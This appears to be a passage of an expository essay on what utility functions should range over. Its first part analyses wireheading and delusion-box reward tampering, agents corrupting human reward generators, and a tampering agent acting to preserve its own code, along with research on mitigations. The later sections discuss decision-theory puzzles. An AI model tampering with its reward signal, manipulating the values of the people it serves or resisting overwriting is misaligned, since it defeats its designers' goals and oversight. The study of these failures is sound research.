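If r = 0.8, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. An agent that is 90% sure of the box can expect at least 0.9 by using it and at most 0.82 by not using it. A lower r lowers the threshold. If the box is there, exploration can raise P as close to 1 as necessary, so the agent will eventually pass the threshold for any r below 1.

These arguments are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and assume that the agent has already explored enough to be confident about the box. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related proposition for finite environments that the agent can only partly observe. If an agent can rewire its reward to a fixed value more than double any reward it could get legitimately, then rewiring is better than every course of action without tampering.

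Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after an experiment published by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954 in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their own brains. *Delusion Box*, a short reference article, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. In doing so, AIXI would be maximizing its utility function correctly, since that function assigns high values to histories with high rewards and the box produces such histories. In the story of the dying friend, an agent of this kind would choose the pill that kills the friend and gives the agent pleasant hallucinations.

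The problem also affects agents that don't maximize rewards. Ring and Orseau describe a goal-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1 when its percepts show that it has reached its goal, with the weight halving for each step of delay. Suppose that actually reaching the goal takes six steps, but three fake percepts would pass the test. Faking success is worth at least P·2⁻³ and real success at most 2⁻⁶, so the agent will use the box if P exceeds 1/8. A third agent, which gets utility for predicting its next percept, can program the box to produce an endless, perfectly predictable sequence.

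Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the delusion box. It gains most from percepts it did not expect, and a box that runs the agent's own program hides the part of the environment it has yet to learn about. Its utility is also a function of the interaction history, so such functions don't always lead to self-delusion. But its utility function is very specialised, and most designers want an agent to do something besides learn.

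### Computing utility from a learned model

People can avoid this kind of delusion, and Hibbard thinks the way they do it suggests a design for artificial agents. He can't see or hear his dogs, so he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content because he cares about their happiness. He is evaluating his model of the world, not his current percepts. Watching a film changes what he sees and hears without changing what he believes about the dogs.

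His proposal has two steps. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its history. Among all candidate programs q, it picks the one that maximises

P(h | q)·P(q)

where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the percepts in h given the actions in h, and P(q) is higher for shorter programs. Unlike AIXI's hypotheses, these programs may include chance. Suppose the agent has received the percepts 1, 0, 1, and one candidate produces a 1 with probability 0.8 at each step. The probability of this history is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Now add a rival program that treats 0 and 1 as equally likely, so that the probability is 0.5³ = 0.125, and let it be two bits shorter, so that its prior is four times as high. The rival wins. But after ten percepts, eight of them 1s, the first program makes the history almost seven times as probable as the rival does, and the agent switches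 to it.

In the second step, the agent computes utility from the model. The model has internal states, which stand for things in the environment that the agent may not observe. Let z be one possible history of those states. Then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q)·u(h, z), summed over all z

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If its model gives a probability of 0.9 that he is healthy, then u(h) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

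The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned any model, so she cannot refer directly to the model's states. She writes specifications instead, such as a name, a description and photographs of John Smith, and the agent looks for something in its model that matches them. A separate training function motivates the agent to learn about its environment before the main utility function replaces it.

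In the simpler of Hibbard's two worked examples, the environment contains a variable s that is either true or false. Every fourth step, s takes a new random value; otherwise it stays the same. At each step the agent guesses what s will be at the next step, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if wrong. Normally the agent's percept shows the current value of s, but the agent can flip a switch, a simple delusion box, that makes the percept show any value the agent chooses.

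The agent can discover that s is distinct from its percept by flipping the switch for a step or two and then flipping it back. The percept returns to its earlier value, so something outside the percept must have stored that value in the meantime. Once the agent has also learned the timing, it can predict s with certainty on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, for an average utility of (3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it left the switch on, it couldn't see s and would have to guess every time, for an average of 0.5, so it leaves the switch off.

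If we change the example so that the guess has to match the percept, the best choice becomes flipping the switch, because the agent can now make the percept show whatever it guessed and be right every time.

| Utility is 1 when the guess matches | Switch off | Switch on |
|---|---|---|
| The percept | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable s in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

In the other example, the agent's utility depends on a variable that it never observes and has to infer from two variables it does observe. The variables follow a regular pattern that has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, so the agent's estimates get worse without new observations.

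Hibbard concludes from these examples that an agent with a model-based utility function must keep observing, because it needs sharp probabilities for the states it cares about to maximise utility. This is too strong, because both examples give the agent utility for a correct guess, which makes accuracy valuable in itself. An agent that cares about John Smith's health gains nothing just by becoming certain. If its model gives a 90% chance that he is healthy, then its estimate after checking on him, averaged over everything it might find, will still be 90%. It has a reason to check only if it can do something for him when he is ill. Hibbard himself points out that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment has no further need of percepts. In general, though, the agent does gain nothing by faking a healthy report, since its model predicts that the fake will not change his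 health.

The proposal has other limits. A specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things, in which case the agent fails or has to keep searching. The designer must therefore know something about the environment in advance, and she couldn't write a model-based utility function for a completely unknown one. No known algorithm finds the best program in the first step, so a real agent would have to use a good approximation. Hibbard supports the proposal with two small examples and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion.

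Hibbard proves that an agent that avoids the delusion box also won't replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy, provided that it changes itself only for a strict improvement, that it discounts the future at a constant rate, and that the environment can neither read nor write its program. The agent won't make the replacement because it judges the new function by the one it has now. Ring and Orseau drop the last assumption in the second half of their paper, where the environment can overwrite the agent's code. They argue that a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box would then behave like one whose only aim is to survive, because losing its code is the one thing that can still lower its reward.

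### The objection that an agent has only sense data

A commenter on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* objected that an agent must first reconstruct the world from its percepts, and concluded that the world-determined functions an agent can calculate are a subset of the perception-determined ones. If g reconstructs the world from percepts and U assigns utility to worlds, the agent computes U(g(percepts)), which is a function of percepts.

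The commenter is right that the agent can compute only from what it has, and Hibbard's u is a function of the history. But the history includes actions as well as percepts. Suppose that s has just taken a new random value and the agent guessed "true". In one history, the switch is off and the percept shows "true", so the guess was right and u = 1. In another, the agent has flipped the switch and set the percept to "true". The model then gives only a 50% chance that s is true, so u = 0.5. The percepts are the same in both histories, so a function of percepts alone would give both the same value.

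This is also why choosing the delusion box counts against a plan. The agent evaluates a future history that includes flipping the switch, and its model predicts that later percepts will carry no information about s. Hibbard notes that if u could not take actions into account, the agent could not allow for this loss of information when comparing plans.

The commenter could reply that an agent also senses its own actions, through a kind of internal sensor. If we count a record of actions as a percept, Hibbard's function becomes perception-determined. But then perception-determined utility no longer implies a preference for the delusion box, because the box rewrites only the signals from outside. Even if the box could also erase the record, the agent would still choose beforehand, using a model in which it flips the switch and then forgets. This is like the person who saves her friend knowing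 that she will later believe he died.

We also learn little about what an agent cares about from knowing that its utility is a function of its interaction history, because any behaviour maximises some such function. Daniel Dewey pointed out in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that the function can simply assign 1 to histories in which the agent acts as it actually does and 0 to the rest.

Hibbard's agent differs in the function inside the average, u(h, z), which takes states of the model. Ideally it would take states of the world, but no agent can observe those directly. The agent can therefore achieve its goals in the world only as well as its model fits the world. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. The dependence on the model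 also raises the question of what happens to the utility function when the agent replaces its model.

### Learning the utility function as well

Hibbard's agent learns its model, but its designer supplies the utility function. Dewey proposed that an agent should learn the utility function too. He was worried that agents trained with rewards would alter their environments to get the rewards, whether or not they did what their designers intended. His value learner starts with a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on the history. It values a completed history at

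V(h) = Σ P(U | h)·U(h), summed over the utility functions U in the pool

*Value learners & wireheading* explains the idea with a drone that delivers a sandwich. Suppose the drone thinks its owner is equally likely to want ham or cheese. The right sandwich is worth 1, or 0.9 if the drone takes the time to ask first, and the wrong one is worth 0. Guessing has an expected value of 0.5. If the drone asks, it will know which utility function is correct by the time it delivers, so asking is worth 0.9. If it applied its present probabilities to that outcome, it would value asking at only 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and would guess instead. A value learner must therefore evaluate each action by the probabilities it will have afterwards.

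*Value learners & wireheading* argues that updating the probabilities of utility functions is an abstract process, not a physical one. The designer fixes P(U | h), and an action can change the probabilities only by changing the evidence in h. This argument responds to the apparent risk of a new kind of wireheading, in which the agent steers itself towards whichever utility function is easiest to satisfy.

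How much protection this gives depends on whether P(U | h) takes account of the drone's actions. Suppose the drone has only a cheese sandwich on board and can fake its owner's answer. If P(U | h) depends only on percepts, faking the answer "cheese" is worth almost 1. If it also takes account of the faking, the probability that the owner wants cheese stays at 0.5 and the drone gains nothing. More generally, the drone cannot plan to convince itself that its owner wants cheese if P(U | h) follows the rules of probability and the drone's own actions are no evidence about its owner's tastes. Under those conditions, the probability that the owner wants cheese after an answer, averaged over the answers the drone might get, must equal the initial 0.5.

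If the owner's tastes can change, the agent may be able to manipulate the owner instead of the evidence. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this corrupting the reward generator. An agent that computes utility from human values might make people easier to please. Hibbard proposes adding a third argument to the utility function so that the agent evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another, such as before it was able to influence their values.

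### Later work on tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, is the main later analysis. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), the analysis separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. The switch in Hibbard's example is input tampering. One design in the 2019 paper defines the agent's objective on its belief about the state of the environment instead of on its observation, which is close to what Hibbard proposed.

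They also give conditions under which an agent has no incentive to tamper if it judges every plan by its current reward function. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests a practical version of that idea. When the agent receives an unexpected reward, it trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both by its current estimates of value and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In seven simulated tasks, with ten runs each, the agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

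One of these tasks contains a delusion box. The agent waters tomatoes, which dry out at random, and can step into a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method worked in this task only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes. This supports Hibbard's diagnosis, but it doesn't show how an agent in such a world would learn the model for itself. The method also needs some initial experience without tampering. In another task, agents without this experience did no better than ordinary learners, while 300 training steps of it were enough in every run.

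In small simulations, agents with access to a shortcut can do badly without settling on exploiting it. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), agents received an intrinsic reward, which they generate for themselves, and some had an action that reset it. All 20 agents without the reset action solved their task, but only 4 of the 20 with it did. Near the end of training, the agents with the reset action used it on only 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing at random. Their behaviour was still fairly close to random, which suggests that the shortcut had mostly stopped them from learning.

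An ideal agent need not give up its task either. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) computes the best possible behaviour in small environments where the agent can tamper with a bounded reward. When tampering carries no penalty, the best plan is to tamper once or twice and still reach the goal. The gain from tampering is only 0.012 or 0.048, depending on the setting, and a small penalty for each use outweighs it. The delusion box argument is about an agent that can secure everything it values by tampering, which these agents could not do.

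An agent that computes utility from a model may choose a plan that scores well only because the model is wrong, even if the agent never tampers with its sensors. Joar Skalse and colleagues studied the corresponding problem for rewards in 2022. They call a substitute for the true reward, or proxy, hackable if a change in behaviour can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. They proved that if the agent can choose from a rich enough range of behaviour, any proxy that is not hackable must either rank behaviours exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equally good. When the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, an informative proxy that is not hackable does exist under mild conditions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a similar impossibility result for learned models, but finds no counterpart to the result for finite sets.

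## How finely outcomes must be described

Two domains can describe the same world in different amounts of detail. One agent's outcomes might include "a week in Boston", while another's include "a week in Boston after turning down Alaska". The axioms of expected utility theory apply to preferences over outcomes, so whether someone breaks them can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes.

### Circular preferences

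Commenters on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* argued at length about a traveller who prefers Alaska to Boston, Boston to California, and California to Alaska. A utility function on the three places would have to satisfy

u(Alaska) > u(Boston) > u(California) > u(Alaska)

No number is greater than itself, so no such function exists, and her preferences violate transitivity.

One commenter replied that a utility function with more inputs would fit the traveller's preferences. Suppose she wants to be in Alaska when she is in Boston, in Boston when she is in California, and in California when she is in Alaska. If each outcome is a pair of her starting place and her destination, the function can assign 1 to going from Boston to Alaska, from Alaska to California and from California to Boston, and 0 to the other six pairs. This is a valid utility function, and she travels in a circle for ever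 by maximising it.

Another commenter objected that these are different preferences. Someone who prefers Alaska to Boston chooses Alaska whenever those are the two options, wherever she happens to be. So suppose the traveller is in Alaska and receives three separate offers. If she can stay or go to Boston, she stays. If she can stay or go to California, she goes to California. If she must leave for either Boston or California, she picks Boston. Her starting place is the same each time, so adding it to the outcomes doesn't help. But we can add what else was on offer:

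| Places on offer | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska and Boston | Alaska | Boston |
| Alaska and California | California | Alaska |
| Boston and California | Boston | California |

Her preferences no longer form a circle, because Alaska with Boston on offer and Alaska with California on offer are now two outcomes. But the function predicts much less. With an ordinary utility function on places, we can predict her choice among all three places from her choices between pairs. The function in the table doesn't determine that choice until someone adds more entries. For ten places, an ordinary function needs ten numbers, while one that takes account of what else was on offer needs 5,110, and her choices from one set of places can't be used to predict her choices from another.

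An outcome can be described so finely that it includes everything the agent does. Dewey described a kind of utility function that assigns 1 to acting as the agent actually acts and 0 to acting otherwise. With outcomes this fine, a function of this kind fits any behaviour, so any behaviour is consistent with the axioms.

### Differences that justify a preference

Some redescriptions nevertheless seem reasonable. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome imagined Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay. He sees choosing Rome over the mountains as cultured, not cowardly. His preferences are consistent if staying at home as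 a coward and staying at home without cowardice count as different outcomes. From best to worst, he then ranks the four outcomes as home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home as a coward.

In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) compares Maurice with an investor called Herb, who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is available, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Few people would call these preferences rational, yet splitting "Fiat" into two outcomes removes the circle, as it did for Maurice.

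Broome answers that we may distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Cowardice makes staying at home worse, so Maurice has a justifier. The return on a Fiat share doesn't depend on what else Herb could have bought, so Herb has none, and his preferences violate transitivity. In a second version of the rule, Broome lets us divide outcomes as finely as we like but requires us to be indifferent between those that don't differ by a justifier. Herb would then have to rank his two Fiat outcomes equally, which is impossible if one is better than Renault and the other is worse than Volkswagen.

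Both versions restrict what people may care about. Many decision theorists follow David Hume, who held that no preference is contrary to reason in itself. On this view, rationality requires only that a person's preferences fit together, and decision theory is neutral about their content. A rule that accepts Maurice's reason and rejects Herb's is not neutral. Broome agrees, and uses the point against the Humeans. He argues that their consistency requirement rules nothing out unless they adopt such a rule, which would mean giving up Hume's view.

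The rule can also be hard to apply. In Filipović's version of the example, Maurice goes mountaineering because, if he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly counts as a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't, but if feeling silly doesn't count, Maurice must ignore something that matters to him. Broome's test is whether the feeling makes the outcome worse, but to judge that, we seem to need to know already whether the feeling is reasonable to mind.

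Some philosophers have tried to limit redescription without judging anyone's desires. In 1996 James Dreier proposed asking Maurice about choices he could never face. Maurice prefers home with Rome on offer to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer home with Rome on offer to mountaineering. He can't choose between those two, because the alternative to home would then be mountaineering, not Rome. But he can imagine the comparison, and if he would rather go mountaineering, his preferences are inconsistent even after redescription. Filipović replies that Herb could pass the same test, since he might well prefer Fiat with Renault on offer to Volkswagen.

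Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that decision theory assumes the description of a problem already includes everything the agent cares about. In an example he takes from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when choosing between the two apples, takes the small one to leave the big one for the host. A description that lists only the fruit omits politeness, which the guest also cares about. Mamou holds that a separate theory must settle what the description should include before decision theory can be used to judge the agent's preferences. Maurice can treat either the list of three outcomes or the list of four as complete, but not both.

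*Utility* uses a similar idea of completeness. It calls a proposition one of the agent's concerns if she doesn't care how it comes true. Someone who wants only to be free of pain has two concerns, being in pain and not being in pain. If she also wants to be rich, she has four, one for each combination.

Filipović objects that a standard like Mamou's doesn't count Herb as violating the axioms, because he really does care what else is on offer. That is true, but the axioms still forbid some preferences. Suppose the traveller doesn't care where she started or what else she could have had, and has never noticed that her preferences form a cycle. Then her outcomes are the three places, and she violates transitivity. This defence works only if there is a fact about what she cares about that doesn't depend on what she chooses. A realist about utility can accept that, but a constructivist who derives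 utilities from choices alone cannot, and needs Broome's rule or some other limit on the outcomes.

Filipović would rather keep coarse outcomes, such as commodities that people can choose and exchange, and accept that rational people sometimes have circular preferences. He notes that the best-known practical argument for transitivity, the money pump, works only at this level. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a small sum to exchange it for a trip to Rome, and another to stay at home instead. Then someone offers him mountaineering again. Refusing would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up with his original trip and less money. He loses this money even though his preferences are transitive over the four fine outcomes (mountaineering, Rome, home as a coward and home without cowardice). Broome calls this a swindle, like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling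 it back to him, because the last offer turns home without cowardice into home as a coward. Filipović replies that the swindler knows nothing that Maurice doesn't.

Few people seem to fall into such traps. Filipović cites a review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig of more than 100 studies, which found no evidence that people who violate the axioms lose money in this way. Coarse outcomes would also leave out something important about what Maurice values. His dislike of cowardice explains why he goes mountaineering, but it would no longer appear in the domain of his utility function.

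### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar problem for the independence axiom in 1967. Suppose the doctor in the epidemic has one dose of medicine and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally. She is indifferent between giving it to Ann and to Bob, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets the dose" and "Bob gets the dose", no utility function represents her preferences, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, and an average can't be higher than both.

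Preferring the coin toss conflicts with independence. Treating Ann is at least as good as treating Bob. By independence, this ranking still holds if each option is given a half chance and Ann is treated otherwise. The first option then gives Ann the dose for certain and the second is the coin toss, so giving Ann the dose must be at least as good as tossing the coin.

The problem goes away if the description of each outcome includes how the patient was chosen. If the doctor simply picks Ann, that is unfair to Bob, who needed the dose as much and never had a chance of getting it. Suppose the outcome in which a patient gets the dose after a fair toss has a utility of 1, and the outcome in which a patient gets it because the doctor picked that patient has a utility of 0.9. The toss then has an expected utility of 1 and picking someone has a utility of 0.9, which matches the doctor's preference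 for the toss.

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina discussed a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat, because she prefers this to simply giving it to one of them. Once the coin has favoured one child, she seems to face her original choice again. If outcomes are described only by who gets the treat, she has the same reason as before to toss again. She no longer has that reason if the description also includes the fact that the other child has already had a fair chance.

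Broome regards unfairness as a justifier, so his rule allows the finer description. But what counts as fair is disputed. According to *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims* (2016), Broome holds that when several people have claims to something indivisible, each person's chance of getting it should be proportional to the strength of their claim. If Ann's claim is twice as strong as Bob's, she should have a 2/3 chance. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that weighted lotteries are unacceptable for indivisible goods. If they are right, the outcome in which Bob wins a weighted lottery has a flaw that Broome's description leaves out.

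The finer outcomes also cause a technical difficulty, because the description of an outcome now includes the chance that it would happen. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes that the agent can rank every lottery over the outcomes, including one that is certain to produce "Ann gets the dose after a fair toss". That lottery is impossible, because a fair toss could also have gone against Ann.

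### Savage's constant acts

The same difficulty is more serious in the theory that Leonard Savage published in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which doesn't assume that anyone has given the agent probabilities. It has three basic ingredients. States are the ways the world might be, as far as the agent doesn't know and can't control them. Consequences are what may happen to the agent, and they play the part of outcomes. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. If act f has consequence f(s) in state s, its expected utility is

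EU(f) = Σ P(s)·u(f(s)), summed over all states s

Savage gives the example of a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the sixth may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first to inspect it, or throw it away. The table expands Savage's descriptions slightly and adds invented utilities.

| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If the sixth egg is rotten |
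|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (1) | Five good eggs ruined by a rotten one (0) |
| Break it into the saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (0.95) | Five-egg omelette, rotten egg in the saucer (0.75) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted (0.7) | Five-egg omelette, rotten egg discarded (0.8) |

If the egg is good with probability 0.9, the bowl is worth 0.9, the saucer is worth 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.93, and throwing the egg away is worth 0.71, so the cook should use the saucer.

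That calculation assumes the probabilities and utilities. Savage's theorem has to derive both from the cook's preferences among acts, using constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. Savage defines preferring one consequence to another as preferring the constant act that yields the first to the constant act that yields the second. He then uses bets to compare probabilities. If the cook would rather win a prize when it rains than win the same prize when it snows, she thinks rain more likely. This inference requires that she prefer winning the prize to not winning it, which only constant acts can establish.

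Constant acts also help to fix the utilities. Suppose an event has probability 0.7 and the cook is indifferent between two acts. One yields a six-egg omelette if the event occurs and five ruined eggs if it doesn't. The other yields a five-egg omelette and a wasted good egg, whatever happens. The five-egg omelette with the wasted egg then has a utility of 0.7.

But no act could yield that consequence in both states, because if the sixth egg is rotten, there is no good egg to waste. The same is true of the other five consequences in the table, since each implies either that the egg was good or that it was rotten. With two states and six consequences, there are 6² = 36 functions from states to consequences. Only nine of them assign each state a consequence that could occur in it, and none of these nine is constant. Savage's theorem requires the cook to have preferences among all 36.

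A coarser description of outcomes can make an act constant, but it can also break another of Savage's assumptions, which Mamou calls state neutrality: the value of a consequence must not depend on the state in which it occurs. If the cook counted both results of throwing the egg away as "five-egg omelette", throwing it away would be a constant act. But she minds wasting a good egg and doesn't mind discarding a rotten one, so this consequence would be worth 0.7 if the egg is good and 0.8 if it is rotten. To satisfy state neutrality, the consequence must include whatever makes the state matter, and this can make constant acts impossible. Complete world histories are the extreme case, because each history specifies which state is actual.

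Savage hoped people could manage with simplified problems, which he called small worlds. Another reply is that the cook can have preferences between acts she could never perform. Filipović points out that constant acts are like the imaginary choices Dreier puts to Maurice in this respect. But Maurice can at least imagine staying at home without feeling like a coward. The cook has to imagine wasting a good egg when the egg is rotten, and it isn't clear what she would be imagining.

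The objection affects Savage's derivation more than the formula for expected utility. Someone who takes probabilities and utilities as given, as Easwaran does in his alternative to representation theorems, doesn't need constant acts to measure them. Jeffrey's theory doesn't need constant acts either, because it assigns value to propositions.

### Desires about oneself

Even a complete world history can leave out something an agent cares about. David Lewis gave the standard example in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). Two gods live in the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is.

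Lewis thought that two gods could know exactly which world is actual and still not know which of the two they each are. But if a belief only narrows down which world is actual, the gods have nothing left to learn. Lewis concluded that what a person believes is in general a property he ascribes to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain. Equivalently, the objects of belief and desire are sets of centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a marked individual and time. The two gods know which world is actual but not which individual in it to mark.

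Desires show the same gap. Suppose a worshipper can bring an offering to only one of the mountains, and each god wants the offering for himself. Both have the same utility function on centred worlds:

| World | Marked individual: god on the tallest mountain | Marked individual: god on the coldest mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Offering goes to the tallest mountain | 1 | 0 |
| Offering goes to the coldest mountain | 0 | 1 |

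A utility function on plain worlds assigns only one number to each world, so it can't distinguish "I get the offering" from "he gets it". If a god is 80% confident that he lives on the tallest mountain, an offering there is worth 0.8 to him and an offering on the coldest mountain is worth 0.2. If he then finds out that he lives on the coldest mountain, his preference reverses, although he has learned nothing new about the world and his basic desire is the same. If his utility function were defined on plain worlds, we would have to say that it had changed.

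Robert Stalnaker has defended a domain of plain worlds. On his view, the two gods don't know which world they are in. A second world might match the first in every general respect and differ only in that the gods have changed places, and neither god can rule out being in it. This also redescribes the outcomes, but it does so by dividing worlds more finely, according to which god occupies which position, whereas Lewis adds a marked individual. Anyone who denies that worlds can differ only in who is where must follow Lewis or find another answer.

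Centred worlds also provide the account of desires about oneself that narrow content needed. Oscar and his twin both want the liquid that fills the lakes around here. We can represent this shared desire as one function on centred worlds, in which the marked individual determines which lakes count. Likewise, a utility function on world histories can represent an agent's valuing its own percepts only if something specifies whose percepts count.

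### Where selfish values come from

This makes selfishness hard to explain if utility functions apply to plain worlds. Wei Dai (2011), in *Where do selfish values come from?*, asks how people can care more about themselves than about others when no one is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain. He considers three ways to design a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends on its own percepts, as AIXI's does.
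- Its utility depends on the world and never changes, and its designer includes a description of the agent that is detailed enough to pick it out.
- Its utility depends on the world but changes as the agent learns. It begins by caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

The second design doesn't fit humans, because we lack the description. The first and third lack what Wei Dai calls reflective consistency, because the agent would want to replace its own way of making decisions. In an example from the discussion under the essay, a selfish agent is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand, the agent thinks it equally likely to become either copy. It expects 0.5 units if the chooser is selfish and 1 unit if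 the chooser is generous, so it wants the chooser to be generous. But once the copies exist, the chooser will be selfish, because that gets it one unit and being generous gets it none. The original agent would therefore rather turn itself into some other kind of agent before the copying.

One commenter saw no mystery, since each of us is connected only to his own nervous system and feels only his own pleasures and pains. Wei Dai replied that this is the first design and has the same problem. Another commenter suggested that a mind can refer to itself without containing a description of itself. A disk address refers to different data on different computers, but it still refers to the same data after someone moves the computer. Similarly, the person a selfish goal is about could depend on whose head the goal is in.

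In Lewis's terms, this commenter's agent has a utility function on centred worlds. A baby can want to be warm without knowing who it is, because it only has to want the marked individual to be warm. This explains how a selfish desire can exist without a description. It doesn't solve the problem of the copies, because two copies can share a function on centred worlds and still want different things, as the gods do. Copies that share a function on plain worlds, and have the same beliefs about the world, want the same things. But to make them selfish, that function must pick out one copy, and the others must then care about that copy instead of themselves.

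Another commenter wondered whether our values are selfish or whether we treat other people's experiences as less real than our own. In the second case, what looks like a selfish utility function would be a false belief about the world.

Wei Dai adds that an agent of the third design would want to freeze its current values, which would turn it into an agent of the second design. A human might instead decide that letting observations change her values was a mistake, and try to restore the earlier ones. If she restored the values she had before her first observation, she would care about everyone again.

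## Valuing propositions instead of complete worlds

Lewis and Stalnaker disagree about what a possible world leaves out, but both evaluate complete worlds. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory instead assigns value to propositions, which can leave almost everything about the world unspecified.

### Reductive utility

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses Jeffrey's theory to argue against a view he calls reductive utility, which combines three claims:

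- A possible world is, more or less, a complete physical configuration of the universe, such as the position and momentum of every particle.
- A rational agent's preferences are a utility function on those worlds.
- The utility function is computable, meaning that a program could work out its value for any world.

Demski couldn't recall anyone setting out this view in writing and admitted he might be attacking a straw man. But each claim has some appeal. The first fits the idea that the physical facts determine everything else. The second lets an agent care about things it never observes, as the doctor does when she counts survivors. The third seems to follow if the agent has to calculate with its utility function.

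Together, the claims imply that the utility function must identify which particles make up people before the doctor can count them. If she cares about beauty or consciousness, it must detect those too. She also can't be unsure how good a world is once she knows all the physical facts about it. Any moral fact she was unsure of would have to follow from the physical ones.

### Jeffrey's averaging rule

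Jeffrey published his theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms soon afterwards. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, motivates the theory with one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. How much a swimmer wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp and drown. Savage needed consequences whose value doesn't depend on such beliefs, but almost anything we might call a consequence could turn out well or badly. Broome allows that complete worlds may be an exception.

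Jeffrey calls the value of a proposition its desirability. For any propositions A and B, desirabilities must satisfy

des(A) = [P(A and B)·des(A and B) + P(A and not B)·des(A and not B)] / P(A)

The desirability of a proposition A is the average desirability of the ways A could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if A is true.

Suppose the swimmer thinks there is a 0.4 chance that she will swim, made up of a 0.04 chance that she will swim and get cramp and a 0.36 chance that she will swim without cramp. With invented desirabilities of −10 for a swim with cramp and 10 for a swim without it, the rule gives

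des(swim) = [0.04·(−10) + 0.36·10] / 0.4 = 8

We can apply the rule again to the swim with cramp. If drowning has a desirability of −1,000, getting cramp without drowning has a desirability of 0, and 1 in 100 swimmers with cramp drown, the average is 0.01·(−1,000) + 0.99·0 = −10, as before. Suppose she then learns that a lifeguard is on duty, which cuts the risk of drowning after a cramp to 1 in 1,000. The desirability of the swim with cramp rises to −1 and that of the swim as a whole to 8.9, although the desirability of drowning is still −1,000.

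The rule doesn't determine which of these numbers comes first. On the reductive view, an agent starts with the utility u(w) of each world w and derives the value of a proposition from it:

des(A) = [Σ P(w)·u(w)] / P(A), summed over the worlds w in which A is true

Desirabilities that come from a utility function in this way always obey Jeffrey's rule. But the swimmer could instead start with a rough idea of how good swims are, think about cramp, and adjust her estimates until they are consistent.

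The agent's own acts are also propositions, which removes one of the difficulties about the doctor who prefers to toss a coin between Ann and Bob. The desirability of "the doctor tosses a coin" is the average of the desirabilities of "she tosses it and Ann gets the dose" and "she tosses it and Bob gets the dose". Because both of these propositions already include the toss, nobody has to rank an impossible lottery that is certain to give Ann the dose after a fair toss.

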